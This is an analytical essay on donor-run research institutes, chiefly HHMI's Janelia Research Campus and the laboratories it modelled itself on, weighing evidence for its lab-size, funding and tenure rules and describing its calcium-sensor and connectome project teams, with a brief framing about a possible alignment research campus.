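# Donor-Run Research Campuses: Janelia, the Flatiron Institute and the Case for an Alignment Campus

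## What a donor-run research campus is, and the laboratories Janelia copied

A donor-run research campus is an institute that a philanthropy owns and runs. The philanthropy employs the scientists, gives them a building and pays for their research. Most charitable money for science is instead given as grants. A foundation invites applications, reviewers rank them, and the winners do the work at a university, which hires the staff and owns the laboratory. Funders call research at their own institutes in-house (or intramural) research, and they call the other approach grant-making. A grant-maker picks people or projects every few years and then has little say over how big a lab grows, who shares which instruments, or what sort of work earns a promotion. A philanthropy that employs its own scientists decides all of these things, but it also has to meet the payroll in bad years.

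The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a biomedical philanthropy that the aviation magnate Howard Hughes founded in 1953, opened the Janelia Research Campus in October 2006 in Ashburn, Virginia, on the Potomac about 55 kilometers upstream of Washington. Its scientists first worked on how circuits of nerve cells process information and how to build better microscopes and image-analysis software. They work in small, independent labs, each run by a group leader whom HHMI expects to keep doing experiments in person. The geneticist Gerald Rubin planned the campus and became its first director. In 2019, he and Erin O'Shea, HHMI's president, reported in *Looking back and looking forward at Janelia* that the campus had more than 350 scientists and accounted for just under 15% of HHMI's annual operating budget. An undated Janelia leaflet gives about 600 employees and $130 million a year.

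The Flatiron Institute in Manhattan is part of the Simons Foundation, which the mathematician and hedge-fund founder Jim Simons set up with his wife Marilyn. It was founded in 2016 and does only computational science. Its researchers write models, simulations and data-analysis code for astrophysics, biology and several other fields, each with its own center. They work alongside research software engineers, who build and maintain scientific code. Both Flatiron and Janelia also employ fellows, who are early-career researchers on short fixed terms, and staff scientists, who do research for the long term without running a lab.

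Long before Janelia, HHMI employed scientists whose labs stayed at universities. It has more than 300 of these "investigators", and Cause IQ's *Program areas at Howard Hughes Medical Institute* gives the institute's own description of the arrangement as employing people "rather than awarding research grants". When HHMI decided on Janelia in 2001, the alternative under discussion was to add 60 more investigators, according to Rubin and O'Shea. Janelia kept the same employer and source of money but put its scientists in one place, under the institute's own rules about lab size, terms and shared staff.

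Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Its researchers work at AI companies, in university groups and at small grant-funded nonprofits. Shared-office hubs such as Constellation and FAR Labs in Berkeley and LISA in London give researchers from many organizations a common workplace without employing most of them. At an alignment campus, a donor would hire the researchers and their supporting engineers, pay for their computing, and commit to this for a decade or more. Such a campus is attractive because short grants make it hard to keep an engineering team together, and researchers at AI companies depend on firms that sell the systems they study.

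It is less clear whether Janelia is the right model to copy. According to Janelia's own history, HHMI's leaders thought around 1999 that biology had too few scientists building new research tools and too few places where experienced scientists could still do experiments rather than manage them. Anyone who wants a Janelia for alignment is assuming that alignment research has similar problems and that Janelia's rules would solve them. HHMI made a similar assumption when it took those rules from older laboratories, mainly Bell Labs and the Medical Research Council Laboratory of Molecular Biology (LMB). "Every idea we have here, I can tell you who we stole it from," Rubin told Harvard Magazine in *The Janelia Experiment*.

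### Bell Labs

AT&T, the American telephone company, set up Bell Labs in 1925 to do research and engineering for its network and for Western Electric, its manufacturing subsidiary. By the late 1960s it had well over ten thousand employees, most of whom designed switches, cables and telephones. Only a small part worked in the research department, which is what people usually mean when they cite Bell Labs as a model.

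Until an antitrust settlement broke up the company in 1984, AT&T held a regulated monopoly over most American telephone service and could recover the cost of Bell Labs through its subscribers' telephone bills. Bell Labs physicists did not have to write grant proposals, and no competitor could undercut AT&T by spending less on research.

Rubin copied the research department's way of working. He lists small groups, leaders who were active at the bench, internal funding, outstanding shared support, limited tenure and a culture that rewarded cooperation, and he adds that senior people mentored junior ones well by working alongside them. Janelia's *Our Model* instead emphasizes frank criticism among colleagues from different disciplines, including about whether a problem is worth studying at all. Rubin also describes high turnover, which was partly true of the department's best-known team. Three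 of its physicists invented the transistor at the end of 1947 and later shared a Nobel Prize for it. John Bardeen left in 1951 and William Shockley a few years later, but Walter Brattain, who had come in 1929, stayed until 1967.

In Janelia's *Models of Inspiration*, HHMI credits Bell Labs with the transistor and the laser, but Bell Labs shares credit for the laser. Arthur Schawlow of Bell Labs and Charles Townes, a Columbia professor who consulted there, published the theory in 1958. Theodore Maiman built the first working laser in 1960 at the research laboratories of Hughes Aircraft, which HHMI then owned. Discoveries often involve several institutions, which makes it hard to count them by institution.

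### The Laboratory of Molecular Biology

The LMB began in 1947 as a small unit of the Medical Research Council (MRC), the British government's funder of medical research, inside the Cavendish Laboratory, Cambridge University's physics department. It moved into its own building in 1962. According to HHMI, it led the world in molecular biology between 1950 and 1980 with never more than 250 scientists and support staff or 30,000 square feet of laboratory space. Its scientists won Nobel Prizes on eight occasions for discoveries from those thirty years, including the structure of DNA, the first three-dimensional structure of a protein, methods for sequencing DNA, monoclonal antibodies, and the use of the worm *C. elegans* to study how cells die. Its present building has laboratory modules of nearly 11,000 square feet, by the figures in Lab Manager's *Innovative Design Key to World-Renowned Facility's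 Success* (2019), so three of them would hold all the laboratory space the LMB had between 1950 and 1980.

The MRC gives the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology a single budget, fixed for five years at a time, which the laboratory can divide as it likes. The laboratory links this arrangement to its scientists' freedom to take on difficult problems. The budget for 2012 to 2017 was almost £170 million, or about £34 million a year, according to the laboratory's *Fast Facts*. It has around 50 group leaders, most of whom manage only four to eight people, according to its *Research Groups*.

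Groups that small cannot own much, so all equipment is communal, and experienced scientists run central facilities that are open to everyone from PhD students upward. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology says its building now holds about 550 scientists and 270 technical and support staff, or roughly one support worker for every two scientists. Max Perutz, the founder, also wanted a canteen because he thought scientists who eat together talk to each other. According to Lab Manager, the restaurant in the new building is the favorite feature of the laboratory's director, Jan Löwe.

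The LMB is an awkward model for the appointments rule that Janelia drew from it. Rubin groups it with Bell Labs as a place of limited tenure and high turnover, but Perutz spent his whole career there, Fred Sanger worked there from 1962 until he retired in 1983, and Sydney Brenner, who began the worm research, stayed for about three decades. The people who came and went must have been mostly students, postdocs and visitors. That fits HHMI's own numbers, which show that four of its investigators at the time of writing had taken their PhDs at the LMB and twelve had been postdocs there, far more than at any other foreign institution.

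### What Janelia took and what it had to do without

HHMI's planners drew six principles from the two laboratories: small groups, group leaders at the bench, internal funding, excellent shared facilities, limited tenure, and a high value on originality and collegiality. These principles support one another. Rubin argues that people have meaningful interactions with only about 20 others, so members of a 20-person group never need to look outside it, while members of a group of about six have to talk to their neighbors. A group that small also lacks most of the skills and machines that a hard problem requires, so the institute has to supply them centrally. It can do so because it pays for everything, which also frees group leaders from writing grants and gives them time for experiments. The institute reviews its scientists internally because university tenure committees have trouble judging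 someone whose best work is joint work.

A place that adopts one rule without the others may therefore get little from it. Rubin made this point to Harvard when its stem-cell scientists visited Janelia. Harvard teaches, relies largely on short government grants, has departments that promote people for their published work, and gives tenure, so he did not think Janelia was a good model for it. *Janelia Farm* (Rubin, 2006) describes the campus as an experiment in the "social engineering of research communities".

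HHMI could easily replace AT&T's monopoly income, since it had an endowment of $16 billion when Janelia opened and the campus budget was $80 million a year. But AT&T's telephone network had also given Bell Labs problems to solve. Managers wanted a solid-state replacement for vacuum tubes and relays long before Bardeen and Brattain made one. Janelia had no such customer, and HHMI broke ground in 2003 without having chosen a biological question. Rubin settled the first research areas through a series of workshops the next year.

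HHMI also had no equivalent of Western Electric. Once a Bell Labs researcher had a working device, thousands of engineers began the long process of making it reliable and cheap. Janelia's founders expected small labs to build tools and hand them on, but Rubin and O'Shea concede that the labs often could not scale the work up. HHMI responded by creating project teams, units of staff specialists that turn a lab's prototype into a tool or dataset others can use. The list of principles includes nothing like these teams, and they look like a small development arm added after the fact.

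Janelia also did not copy the high proportion of PhD students at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology (LMB). An undated LMB page lists about 80 PhD students among 320 people doing research, or one in four. At Janelia in 2019, one in ten of the 190 people working in the labs was a PhD student. Janelia grants no degrees, so its students earn theirs from partner universities, including Cambridge; 23 had finished in the first twelve years. The LMB is in a university town and gets a new class of students every autumn, while HHMI put Janelia on a farm estate in Virginia to keep it away from ordinary academic culture.

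### Three smaller models

HHMI also studied three institutes that were neither rich monopolies nor Nobel factories, and each had one rule worth borrowing.

Janelia took the idea of time-limited appointments from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL). EMBL's group leaders get five years, then almost always a final four. About 15% receive indefinite appointments, and only for taking on administrative duties. According to Janelia, the reasoning is that if nearly everyone leaves on the same schedule regardless of merit, colleagues have less reason to compete and more reason to cooperate.

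The Carnegie Institution's Department of Embryology, on the campus of Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, allowed every group leader, including new appointees and the director, up to eight additional researchers. Its staff hold five-year appointments that the director can renew, and they share all large equipment.

Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory on Long Island showed that a physically isolated institute without tenure could do well if it brought in many outside visitors. Its meetings and courses draw about 12,000 people a year. Janelia's 96-room guest house, mainly for conference attendees, serves the same purpose.

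None of the three relied entirely on internal funding. Carnegie got half of its money from outside and Cold Spring Harbor about 80%. EMBL group leaders could apply for external grants, though people at EMBL disagreed about this policy. Janelia's rule that its scientists may not seek any outside grants therefore follows the example of Bell Labs and the LMB.

### From famous laboratories to rules

HHMI picked laboratories because they had succeeded, looked for what they had in common, and built a campus with those features. It studied only what Janelia's history calls "the most productive periods" of the LMB and Bell Labs. This method cannot distinguish a cause of success from a feature that was common at the time. In 1955 many laboratories had small groups and a professor who still did experiments, because science had little money and few postdocs. If most of the forgotten laboratories of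 1955 also had small groups, small groups do not explain the LMB's success.

The remedy is to look at laboratories that had the same features and achieved little. HHMI's published account includes none, since all five of its models succeeded. Some later research on the LMB has the same problem. Work by Luka Gebel and two Cambridge colleagues, announced in King's College London's *A management strategy for scientific breakthrough* (2024), attributes the LMB's prizes largely to a clear management strategy, but it too studies only one celebrated laboratory.

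J. Rogers Hollingsworth, a historian at the University of Wisconsin, came closer to a real test. *Research organizations and major discoveries in twentieth-century science* (Hollingsworth, 2002) draws on case studies of about 200 research organizations in Britain, France, Germany and the United States. He defined a major discovery in biomedicine as a finding or process that gives scientists in many fields a new way of thinking about an important problem. He identified such discoveries by prizes instead of his own taste: the Nobel Prizes in medicine and (where relevant) chemistry, the Copley Medal, and the Lasker, Horwitz and Crafoord prizes. He and his colleagues also searched the Nobel archives and added work that had reached the committees' shortlists up to 1940 or had drawn ten nominations in each of three years before then. They then traced each discovery to the laboratories where it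 happened and credited every organization involved, which is a sensible way to handle cases like the laser.

Hollingsworth compared the organizations that made major discoveries with a control group of organizations that had high reputations and distinguished scientists but had rarely produced a major discovery. The discovering organizations were free to make their own appointments and could move quickly into new subjects. They had a moderate variety of disciplines, whose members were in constant contact through journal clubs, meals and joint papers. Their leaders could see where a field was going and could criticize people without demoralizing them. Organizations in the control group tended to have rigid divisions between departments, central control over budgets and research programs, or so many disciplines that people could no longer follow one another's work. These problems were worse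 in very large organizations.

Major discoveries were also concentrated in relatively few organizations. *Organizational and institutional influences on creativity in scientific research* (Heinze, Shapira and colleagues, 2009) reports that the American part of Hollingsworth's project covered 128 organizations, of which only 28 had two or more major discoveries in the first half of the twentieth century. Hollingsworth names six "national champions" worldwide: the Rockefeller Institute in New York (later Rockefeller University), the Institut Pasteur, Cambridge University, Caltech, Harvard's College of Arts and Sciences and the Johns Hopkins medical school. The Rockefeller Institute ranks first.

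The Rockefeller Institute is the closest match to Janelia in the study, though it is not among HHMI's five models. John D. Rockefeller founded it in 1901. His scientific advisers wanted to attach it to a university, but he and his philanthropic adviser Frederick Gates refused, because they wanted scientists to have proper salaries and no teaching or medical practice to distract them. It had no academic departments. Recruiting was hard at first, since senior professors would not leave secure posts for a risky new institute and some younger scientists feared losing their freedom if a rich man funded their work. The director, Simon Flexner, ended up with a staff of outsiders and immigrants from several countries and disciplines, which Hollingsworth thinks turned out to be an advantage. By his count, this small institute produced more major biomedical discoveries than all the Kaiser Wilhelm and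 Max Planck institutes together.

Janelia matches Hollingsworth's list fairly well. Its mix of disciplines, cafeteria, modest size and independence from university departments all fit. But he counts central decisions about research programs and numbers of personnel among the things that hold discovery back, and Janelia makes both kinds of decision when it chooses research areas from above and caps the size of every lab. Perhaps this does little harm where lab leaders are free within those limits, but his study cannot settle that.

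Hollingsworth's comparison has other weaknesses. The researchers started from the discoveries and described the organizations afterward, so they knew the outcome before they judged whether a place had "moderate" diversity or too much of it. The control group also consists of respected institutions, so it would not include a laboratory that had small groups, active leaders and steady money but failed. The comparison is therefore between excellent laboratories and the very best, and it does not show whether failed ones shared the features of the LMB.

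The evidence on group size is better, because other researchers have measured it across ordinary groups as well as famous ones. Heinze and colleagues review a UNESCO study of more than 1,200 research groups in six countries, which Frank Andrews published in 1979. Output per head fell markedly once a group passed four to six members, especially in academic natural science, and quality suffered more than quantity. Larger groups could do as well if they had a coherent program and a leader who gave a lot of time to research. The study is old and correlational, but its threshold is close to the LMB's four to eight and to Janelia's cap. A much larger analysis of more than 50 million teams, described in The Conversation, found that small teams tended to disrupt a field by drawing on older and less popular ideas, while large ones developed recent and popular ones. A team in that analysis is the people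 behind a single piece of work, though, so a Janelia lab of six can be part of a team of thirty.

The evidence for steady internal funding is weaker. Heinze and colleagues found stable sponsorship, along with small groups and access to varied technical skills, in their twenty case studies from nanotechnology and human genetics, and they worry about the shift toward competitive grants. But all twenty were cases of highly creative work, so their study, like HHMI's, doesn't show whether less creative groups had the same conditions.

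The rule against tenure has the least evidence behind it. The LMB's most famous scientists stayed for decades, EMBL's argument for turnover rests on a belief about how colleagues behave, and Hollingsworth describes the repeatedly successful organizations as choosing broad-minded scientists for permanent positions. Rubin and O'Shea can point out that many of Janelia's recruits gave up academic tenure to come. This shows that good scientists will accept jobs without tenure, but not that they do better work when their appointments have an end date.

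## Janelia's rules on lab size, money and terms for group leaders

Rubin explained the thinking behind Janelia in the journal *Cell* in 2006, a few months before the campus opened. He wrote that American research had "shifted too far to the conservative" (quoted in Harvard Magazine). He thought it lacked places where people from several disciplines could spend 15 or 20 years on one hard biological problem, far longer than any government grant lasts.

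HHMI wrote its rules for group leaders to make that kind of work possible. Rubin called the campus an experiment, but it has no control group, and HHMI introduced all the rules together at a single site. Janelia's own record therefore cannot show how much each rule contributed, so the case for each has to rest on other evidence.

### The rules and HHMI's reasons

HHMI caps the size of every lab at Janelia. According to C&EN, the American Chemical Society's news magazine, the plan in 2004 was for groups of fewer than six people that would join into larger teams to work on problems that required them. When HHMI (2006) announced its second round of recruits, each group leader was to have two to six lab members. One reason for the cap was Rubin's argument that people deal closely with only about 20 others, and the other was that a leader with few people to manage has time to do science.

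Group leaders also have to work at the bench. An HHMI survey of its investigators at universities confirmed Rubin's suspicion that most professors who run a lab no longer have time for experiments. Rubin and O'Shea add that new assistant professors soon give up hands-on work to write grants, teach and manage. Janelia therefore relieves its group leaders of teaching, grant-writing and most administration. The survey didn't measure whether professors' science suffers when they leave the bench, though, and someone who directs 15 people may well achieve more that way than by doing her own experiments.

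The strictest rule is about outside money. Janelia's *Grants, Fellowships, and Awards* policy, which dates from 2008 and was last updated in January 2025, forbids researchers to apply for or accept grants from any government, American or foreign. They may not be listed even as unpaid consultants on another institution's government grant application, although a lab head may write a letter promising to collaborate for free if the grant is awarded. The policy also forbids grants from companies and other nonprofits. In unusual circumstances Janelia itself may apply to a nonprofit, but only for at least $1 million and only for a shared facility or a large project team. Postdocs may compete for certain prestigious fellowships, such as those of the Helen Hay Whitney Foundation, but HHMI pays the winners in the foundation's place while they are at Janelia.

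Rubin and O'Shea justify the rule by saying that internal money lets Janelia work on a subject before the funding agencies value it. Rubin also told Harvard Magazine that the bureaucracy and short time horizons of outside grants get in the way of work across disciplines. Both points are plausible, but the rule puts group leaders at a disadvantage when they leave, because they lack the record of winning grants that universities care about. Janelia reduces this problem a little by letting a researcher who is about to leave apply for a grant through another institution, provided the director approves and the money starts after the move. McMurray (2026) reports in *Janelia sunsets rodent work, launches transparent fish project* that one group leader still worried about competing for ordinary academic jobs without early-career funding or a long list of papers.

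Nobody at Janelia has tenure. Rubin wanted turnover, and he hoped to attract people who would rather have a million dollars a year for research than "a salary for life". Enough people accepted these terms to fill the campus. HHMI chose seven group leaders from more than 300 applicants in the first round of recruitment, according to The Scientist's *Janelia Farm staffing up*.

The last rule is about how HHMI judges people. Under the 2004 plan, reviewers would look at originality, creativity, collegiality and perceived potential, and would not count papers or reward short-term productivity. Rubin and O'Shea report that Janelia gives explicit credit for contributions to joint work when it hires, reviews performance and allocates resources. They acknowledge that this is difficult because nearly all of Janelia's scientists will eventually need a job elsewhere, and other institutions tend to give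 credit by author order. A scientist who helps with a neighbor's project may therefore have a harder time finding that job. Since January 2026, under HHMI's *Immediate Access To Research*, reviewers have also had to judge the latest preprint of a paper instead of the journal version. That should reduce the influence of famous journals inside HHMI, but the policy doesn't apply to hiring committees elsewhere.

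### How the terms changed

HHMI has kept the same principles since 2006 but changed most of the numbers. Harvard Magazine reported in early 2007 that group leaders got five-year renewable appointments. HHMI's own announcement said the first appointment lasted six years, and Janelia Farm's *Current Scientific Competitions*, a web page archived in 2013, still listed six years.

| Terms for new group leaders | First appointment | After that | Lab members |
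|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 to 2013 | Six years | Review for renewal every five years | Up to six |
| 2019, early-career | Five years | One more term of five years | Two, then a larger group |
| 2025–26 | Five years to a review | Up to five more years | Two, then four |

Under the 2019 terms, an early-career group leader can stay for at most ten years, whereas a group leader hired in 2006 could in principle have kept renewing. The starting lab size also fell from as many as six people to two. Janelia had offered a post much like the new one from the beginning, since the independent fellows it hired in 2006 had five years and up to two lab members each. In effect, the 2019 terms gave a fellow the title of group leader and the chance of a second five years.

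Rubin and O'Shea also described a senior track. Senior group leaders were to make up about a third of the leaders in each research area and help recruit and mentor the junior ones. HHMI could renew their seven-year terms once, for a total of 14 years. Janelia's two calls for new group leaders in its 2025–26 hiring round offer only the ten-year terms, although Rubin was still a senior group leader in June 2026. Janelia also puts less emphasis on youth than it did. In 2019 it planned to hire more people very early in their careers, encouraged by the record of the 20% of group leaders who had come straight from graduate school. One of the recent calls, for inventors of new experimental tools, is open to scientists at any career stage.

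An early-career leader who reaches ten years can compete for a "transfer ticket", an appointment as an HHMI investigator at another institution. A leader who does not pass the assessment, which HHMI calls a transition review, gets two years of transitional funding, roughly $1.5 million in all. Senior leaders instead get about three years of their annual budget.

Janelia (2022) announced that two group leaders had moved to universities. Gwyneth Card, who came in 2010 soon after her PhD and studied how flies choose an escape, went to Columbia. Tzumin Lee, who came in 2009 and had already been a university professor, went to Michigan. Both stayed for more than ten years because they had arrived under the older terms. Card planned to take 10,000 fly lines with her, so a group leader can move a whole research program to a university. The announcement names only people who got university jobs,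 and the success rate can't be calculated without the number who tried.

### Ten years under the current rules

Janelia's call in computation and theory closed on November 4, 2025, and interviews took place on campus on February 5 and 6, 2026. A computational biologist hired through that call could finish her PhD in the summer of 2026 and start that September.

Janelia pays for two scientists in her lab. She hires a postdoc and a programmer, does much of the analysis herself, and uses the shared facilities for microscope time and engineering. She writes no grant applications. In 2031 reviewers read her preprints and ask what she has contributed to her own projects and other people's. She passes the review, and from September 2031 Janelia pays for four scientists. By September 2036 it will have funded 30 scientist-years in her lab, ten in the first five years and 20 in the next five. Under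 the 2006 rules, a group leader with a full lab of six would have had 60 over the same ten years.

If HHMI keeps the exit terms it published in 2019, her transition review comes near the end of that decade. If she passes, she becomes an HHMI investigator at a university, and HHMI keeps paying for her research. In 2007 HHMI was spending $470 million a year on just over 300 investigators, or about $1.5 million each. If she fails, HHMI gives her about $1.5 million in total, spread over two years, and by September 2038 she has to fund her research with grants.

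So the gap between winning and losing is very large, which weakens the idea Janelia took from EMBL that colleagues on fixed terms have less reason to compete. Janelia's leaders leave on schedule, but they compete for a prize before they go. HHMI can reply that its reviewers reward cooperation, so leaders win by being good colleagues. That may be true, but it depends entirely on how the reviewers behave, and they too have to pick out an individual.

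The limit is also short for the problems that Rubin wanted to solve. A leader has ten years for work that he expected to take 15 or 20. HHMI's answer was to plan for each research area to last 15 years, so that it would outlast any one leader. In June 2026, however, Janelia announced that it would close two research areas early and phase out work on rodents. According to McMurray, leaders of rodent labs have about three years to finish and find new posts, and Janelia plans to give each of them an additional $1 million in transitional funding. A leader who opened a mouse lab in September 2021 could have hoped to stay until 2031 but now has to leave around the middle of 2029. One of the affected leaders complained that four or five years is long enough to set up this kind of experiment but not to publish the results. Internal funding had protected these scientists from grant committees, but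 it also left them dependent on a single funder.

### Whether two people can do the work of five

Rubin and O'Shea defended their decision to cut the starting lab to two members. They believe that a leader who can concentrate on research and use Janelia's shared facilities has the equivalent of a group of five at a typical university, but they offer no data for this.

Their headcounts lend it some support. Subtracting the 41 group leaders and the 190 people in their labs from the 2019 total leaves around 120 scientists in the project teams and shared facilities, or about three for each lab. Two lab members plus three specialists makes five. But this overstates the help each lab gets, because project teams work on their own products and universities have shared facilities too, so only the difference in support should count. On the other hand, 40% of the people in Janelia's labs were scientific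 staff, whereas university groups consist largely of trainees, and Janelia's group leaders also do hands-on research.

By the same headcounts, the average lab had between four and five members besides its leader, so Janelia was not yet running on labs of two. Its achievements up to 2019 came mostly from groups of about the size that Rubin and O'Shea ascribe to a university, plus the shared staff. They are therefore little evidence of how well a lab of two performs.

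The UNESCO study's threshold of four to six members is a good argument for a cap of six, but it gives no reason to go down to two, since adding a third or fourth person should still have helped. Janelia's decision to allow four scientists in the second five years suggests that its managers see the value of a somewhat larger lab. A proper test would compare Janelia's recruits with the finalists who turned the job down or narrowly missed it, and follow both groups for ten years.

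### Small teams and disruptive papers

The much larger analysis that The Conversation described is *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* by Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019). They analyzed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014 and asked whether later work treated each one as a new starting point or as a continuation of earlier work.

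Their measure, the disruption index, depends on what later papers cite. Take a paper P and the papers in its reference list. Let *a* be the number of later papers that cite P and none of its references, *b* the number that cite both, and *c* the number that cite only the references. The index is

D = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*).

The index, D, runs from −1 to 1. If six later papers cite a paper P but not its references, two cite both, and 12 cite only the references, then D is (6 − 2)/20, or 0.2. A high score means that P has displaced the work it was built on. Papers that led to Nobel Prizes tend to score high, which is some evidence that the index tracks what people mean by a breakthrough.

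They found that a solo author was as likely as a team of five to write one of the most cited 5% of papers, but 72% more likely to write one of the most disruptive 5%. Teams of ten wrote highly cited papers about 50% more often. Differences in subject explained only a small part of this. Most of the effect appeared when the same people moved between smaller and larger teams, so the cause isn't simply that original people like to work alone.

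Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli (2025) later criticized the index itself in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, pointing out that reference lists have grown longer over the decades. The more references P has, the more likely a later paper is to cite at least one of them, which raises *b* and *c* and lowers the score even if P is just as original. Petersen and his colleagues supported this argument by comparing two kinds of article in the same journal that differed mainly in length. When they reanalyzed the link with team size, disruption fell only slightly as teams grew, and from about eight authors upward it rose.

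Vincent Holst, Andres Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset artefacts are the hidden drivers of the declining disruptiveness in science*, found a different fault. If a database has lost a paper's reference list, *b* and *c* are both zero, and the paper gets a perfect score of 1 from its first citation. They were criticizing another study that had used the index to argue that science is becoming less disruptive. The problem could still matter for team size if the missing lists are mostly in old records, since older papers tend to have fewer authors.

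Even if the original result holds up, it doesn't clearly support Janelia's cap on lab size, because Rubin wanted small labs so that they would combine into the kind of large team that the study found less disruptive.

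## How Janelia's project teams built calcium sensors and a fly wiring diagram

Janelia's best-known products came from groups far larger than any of its labs. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* (Scheffer, Xu et al., 2020) maps part of a fruit fly's brain. The paper has more than 100 authors, and checking the map by hand took over 50 person-years. A new group leader and two lab members working full-time would need about 17 years for the checking alone. Janelia assigns work of this size to project teams, which are exempt from its cap on lab size.

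### Why the labs could not do it alone

Putting tool-builders next to the scientists who needed their tools sped up invention, as Janelia's founders had expected, but developing the inventions further was difficult. A prototype usually works for its maker, in one kind of cell or one strain of fly. Before hundreds of other labs can rely on it, somebody has to make many versions, test them all in the same way, find out where they fail and send out the best ones. Half the people in Janelia's labs in 2019 were postdocs, who stay for a few years and need papers of their own to get their next job, so testing hundreds of versions of a protein doesn't help them much.

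Rubin had already run into this at Berkeley, where he led the sequencing of the fly genome, which ended in 2000. In *Building genetic tools in Drosophila research* (2016), an interview with the biologist Ross Cagan, he recalled winning a grant and recruiting younger scientists, many of whom got bored or took jobs in industry. Because he had staked his reputation on the project, he had to give it more and more of his own time, and he was glad of help from the company Celera Genomics. He also complained that universities did not hire people to build tools. He said physics departments saw optics as old physics and wanted string theorists, so they had no job for someone with a new microscope, while biologists cared about hypotheses, not tools.

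Project teams differ from labs in their leaders, staff and goals. A project scientist runs each team with advice from group leaders and senior management, an arrangement that Rubin and O'Shea compare to a biotech start-up. The teams consist almost entirely of career scientific staff, whose skills differ from those of the people who will use the product. For instance, the team that makes sensors for neuroscientists mostly does protein engineering and high-throughput testing. A lab can stop once it has shown that an idea works, but a project team has to turn the idea into something that strangers can use.

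Janelia Research Campus' website for the *Male CNS Connectome* lists ten project teams, including GENIE, which makes the calcium sensors, and FlyEM, which maps the fly's nervous system. Rubin and O'Shea argue that the teams have had a disproportionate impact because their tools and datasets speed up work in hundreds of other labs. GENIE and FlyEM are good evidence for this, but they are the successes, so they can't show how often managers pick a prototype that doesn't deserve a team. Such a mistake would be expensive, since a team requires many salaries for years.

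### How GCaMP turns calcium into light

GCaMP is a protein that glows more brightly when there is more calcium around it. Neuroscientists use it to see which nerve cells in a living brain are active. When a nerve cell fires, channels in its membrane open and calcium ions flow in. The electrical pulse, or spike, lasts about a millisecond, but the cell takes much longer to pump the calcium back out, so a camera has time to record the glow.

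The protein has three parts. The middle part is green fluorescent protein, a barrel-shaped jellyfish protein with a light-absorbing chemical group, the chromophore, inside. Protein engineers joined this protein's two original ends and cut it open at a new place close to the chromophore. They attached calmodulin, a natural protein that binds up to four calcium ions, to one of the new ends. They attached M13, a short piece of an enzyme, to the other. Calmodulin grips M13 when it is carrying calcium.

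1. While the cell is quiet, it contains little calcium, and calmodulin does not grip M13. The opening in the barrel lets water reach the chromophore, which carries a proton and in that state absorbs very little blue light. The protein is dim.
2. The cell fires and calcium flows in. The ions bind to calmodulin, which wraps itself around M13.
3. This movement changes the shape of the whole protein and closes off the opening. The chromophore loses its proton, absorbs blue light from the microscope and gives off green light.
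4. The cell pumps the calcium out, the ions leave calmodulin, the opening returns and the protein dims again.

Because GCaMP is a protein, a biologist can put its gene into one chosen type of cell, and those cells then make the sensor. Most earlier work used synthetic dyes, which experimenters had to inject into the tissue and which did not target one type of cell.

Other labs had worked all of this out before Janelia opened. Roger Tsien's lab in San Diego made calcium sensors out of fluorescent proteins in 1997, and two years later showed that green fluorescent protein still glows after this kind of cutting and rejoining. Junichi Nakai, Masamichi Ohkura and Keiji Imoto in Japan published the first GCaMP in 2001. Nakai's group and Michael Kotlikoff's at Cornell together produced a second version, GCaMP2, in 2006. It worked in living mice, but it was too dim and responded too weakly to detect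 single spikes reliably.

### What GENIE added

The first big improvement at Janelia came from a lab. Lin Tian, Loren Looger and their colleagues published GCaMP3 in 2009. They reported that, compared with GCaMP2, it was three times as bright at rest, had three times the range of brightness between low and high calcium, and bound calcium about 1.3 times as tightly. Their search was still fairly small and was guided by what they knew of the protein's structure.

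Before GENIE, protein engineers had mostly tested sensors as purified protein in solution or in cells that do not fire, where calcium changes slowly. A sensor that did well in these tests could still perform poorly in the brain. GENIE's staff set up a routine process for testing many sensors in nerve cells. They used the protein's structure to choose which amino acids to change, made the altered genes, and used a virus to carry each gene into rat neurons growing in small wells. Electrodes then made the neurons fire a known number of times while a camera recorded how much and how fast the cells brightened. The staff combined the changes that helped and ran the test again. Only the best candidates went on to flies, zebrafish and mice, where each test takes much longer.

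The team tried more than 400 variants to develop GCaMP6, which Tsai-Wen Chen, Douglas Kim and their colleagues published in 2013. It reliably detected single spikes in nerve cell bodies in the visual cortex of mice. They released slow, medium and fast versions because a sensor that binds calcium tightly responds to small amounts but releases it more slowly. An experimenter would choose the slow version to catch every spike of a quiet cell and the fast one to find out exactly when a busy cell fired.

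Later versions eased this trade-off. The jGCaMP7 sensors (the "j" is for Janelia) came out in 2019. For the jGCaMP8 sensors, published in 2023, the developers replaced M13 with a piece of a different enzyme. The jGCaMP8 sensors reach half their full brightness about two milliseconds after calcium rises, which is close to the length of a spike.

By 2019 other scientists had cited the three papers on the GCaMP series over 3,600 times, according to Rubin and O'Shea. Addgene, a nonprofit that stores and ships plasmids (small rings of DNA that carry a gene), had sent out over 4,800 copies of GCaMP plasmids that Janelia's scientists had deposited. The three papers are probably the ones from 2009, 2012 and 2013. If so, GENIE deserves only part of the credit, because GCaMP3 came from a lab. HHMI intended labs to make prototypes and teams to turn them into products.

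GENIE probably gave neuroscientists good sensors some years sooner than they would otherwise have had them, though citation counts cannot show how many. Nakai's group kept improving its own design, Robert Campbell's lab at the University of Alberta published a family of sensors in several colors in 2011, and Haruhiko Bito's lab in Tokyo published a competing set in 2019. Some lab would surely have made a sensor better than GCaMP3 without GENIE. But none of these university labs had a permanent staff to test hundreds of variants in neurons, release the best ones and start again, and Janelia did this for more than a decade.

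### How FlyEM maps a brain

A connectome is a wiring diagram of a nervous system that shows every nerve cell and every synapse, the contact where one cell passes a signal to another. Biologists need an electron microscope to make one, because the thinnest branches of a fly's nerve cells are usually about 50 nanometers across, and sometimes only 15, which is too fine for an ordinary light microscope to tell apart.

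The idea came from the LMB, one of the laboratories that HHMI copied, where Rubin had done his PhD under Sydney Brenner. In 1986 John White, Brenner and two colleagues there published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 nerve cells. More than 30 years later, complete maps still existed only for animals with a few hundred nerve cells, such as the worm and the larva of a sea squirt, according to *Information flow, cell types and stereotypy in a full olfactory connectome* (Schlegel, Bates and colleagues, 2021). In larger brains, biologists had either mapped everything in a tiny block of tissue or followed a few chosen cells across a bigger one. FlyEM set out to map everything in a large part of a fly's brain.

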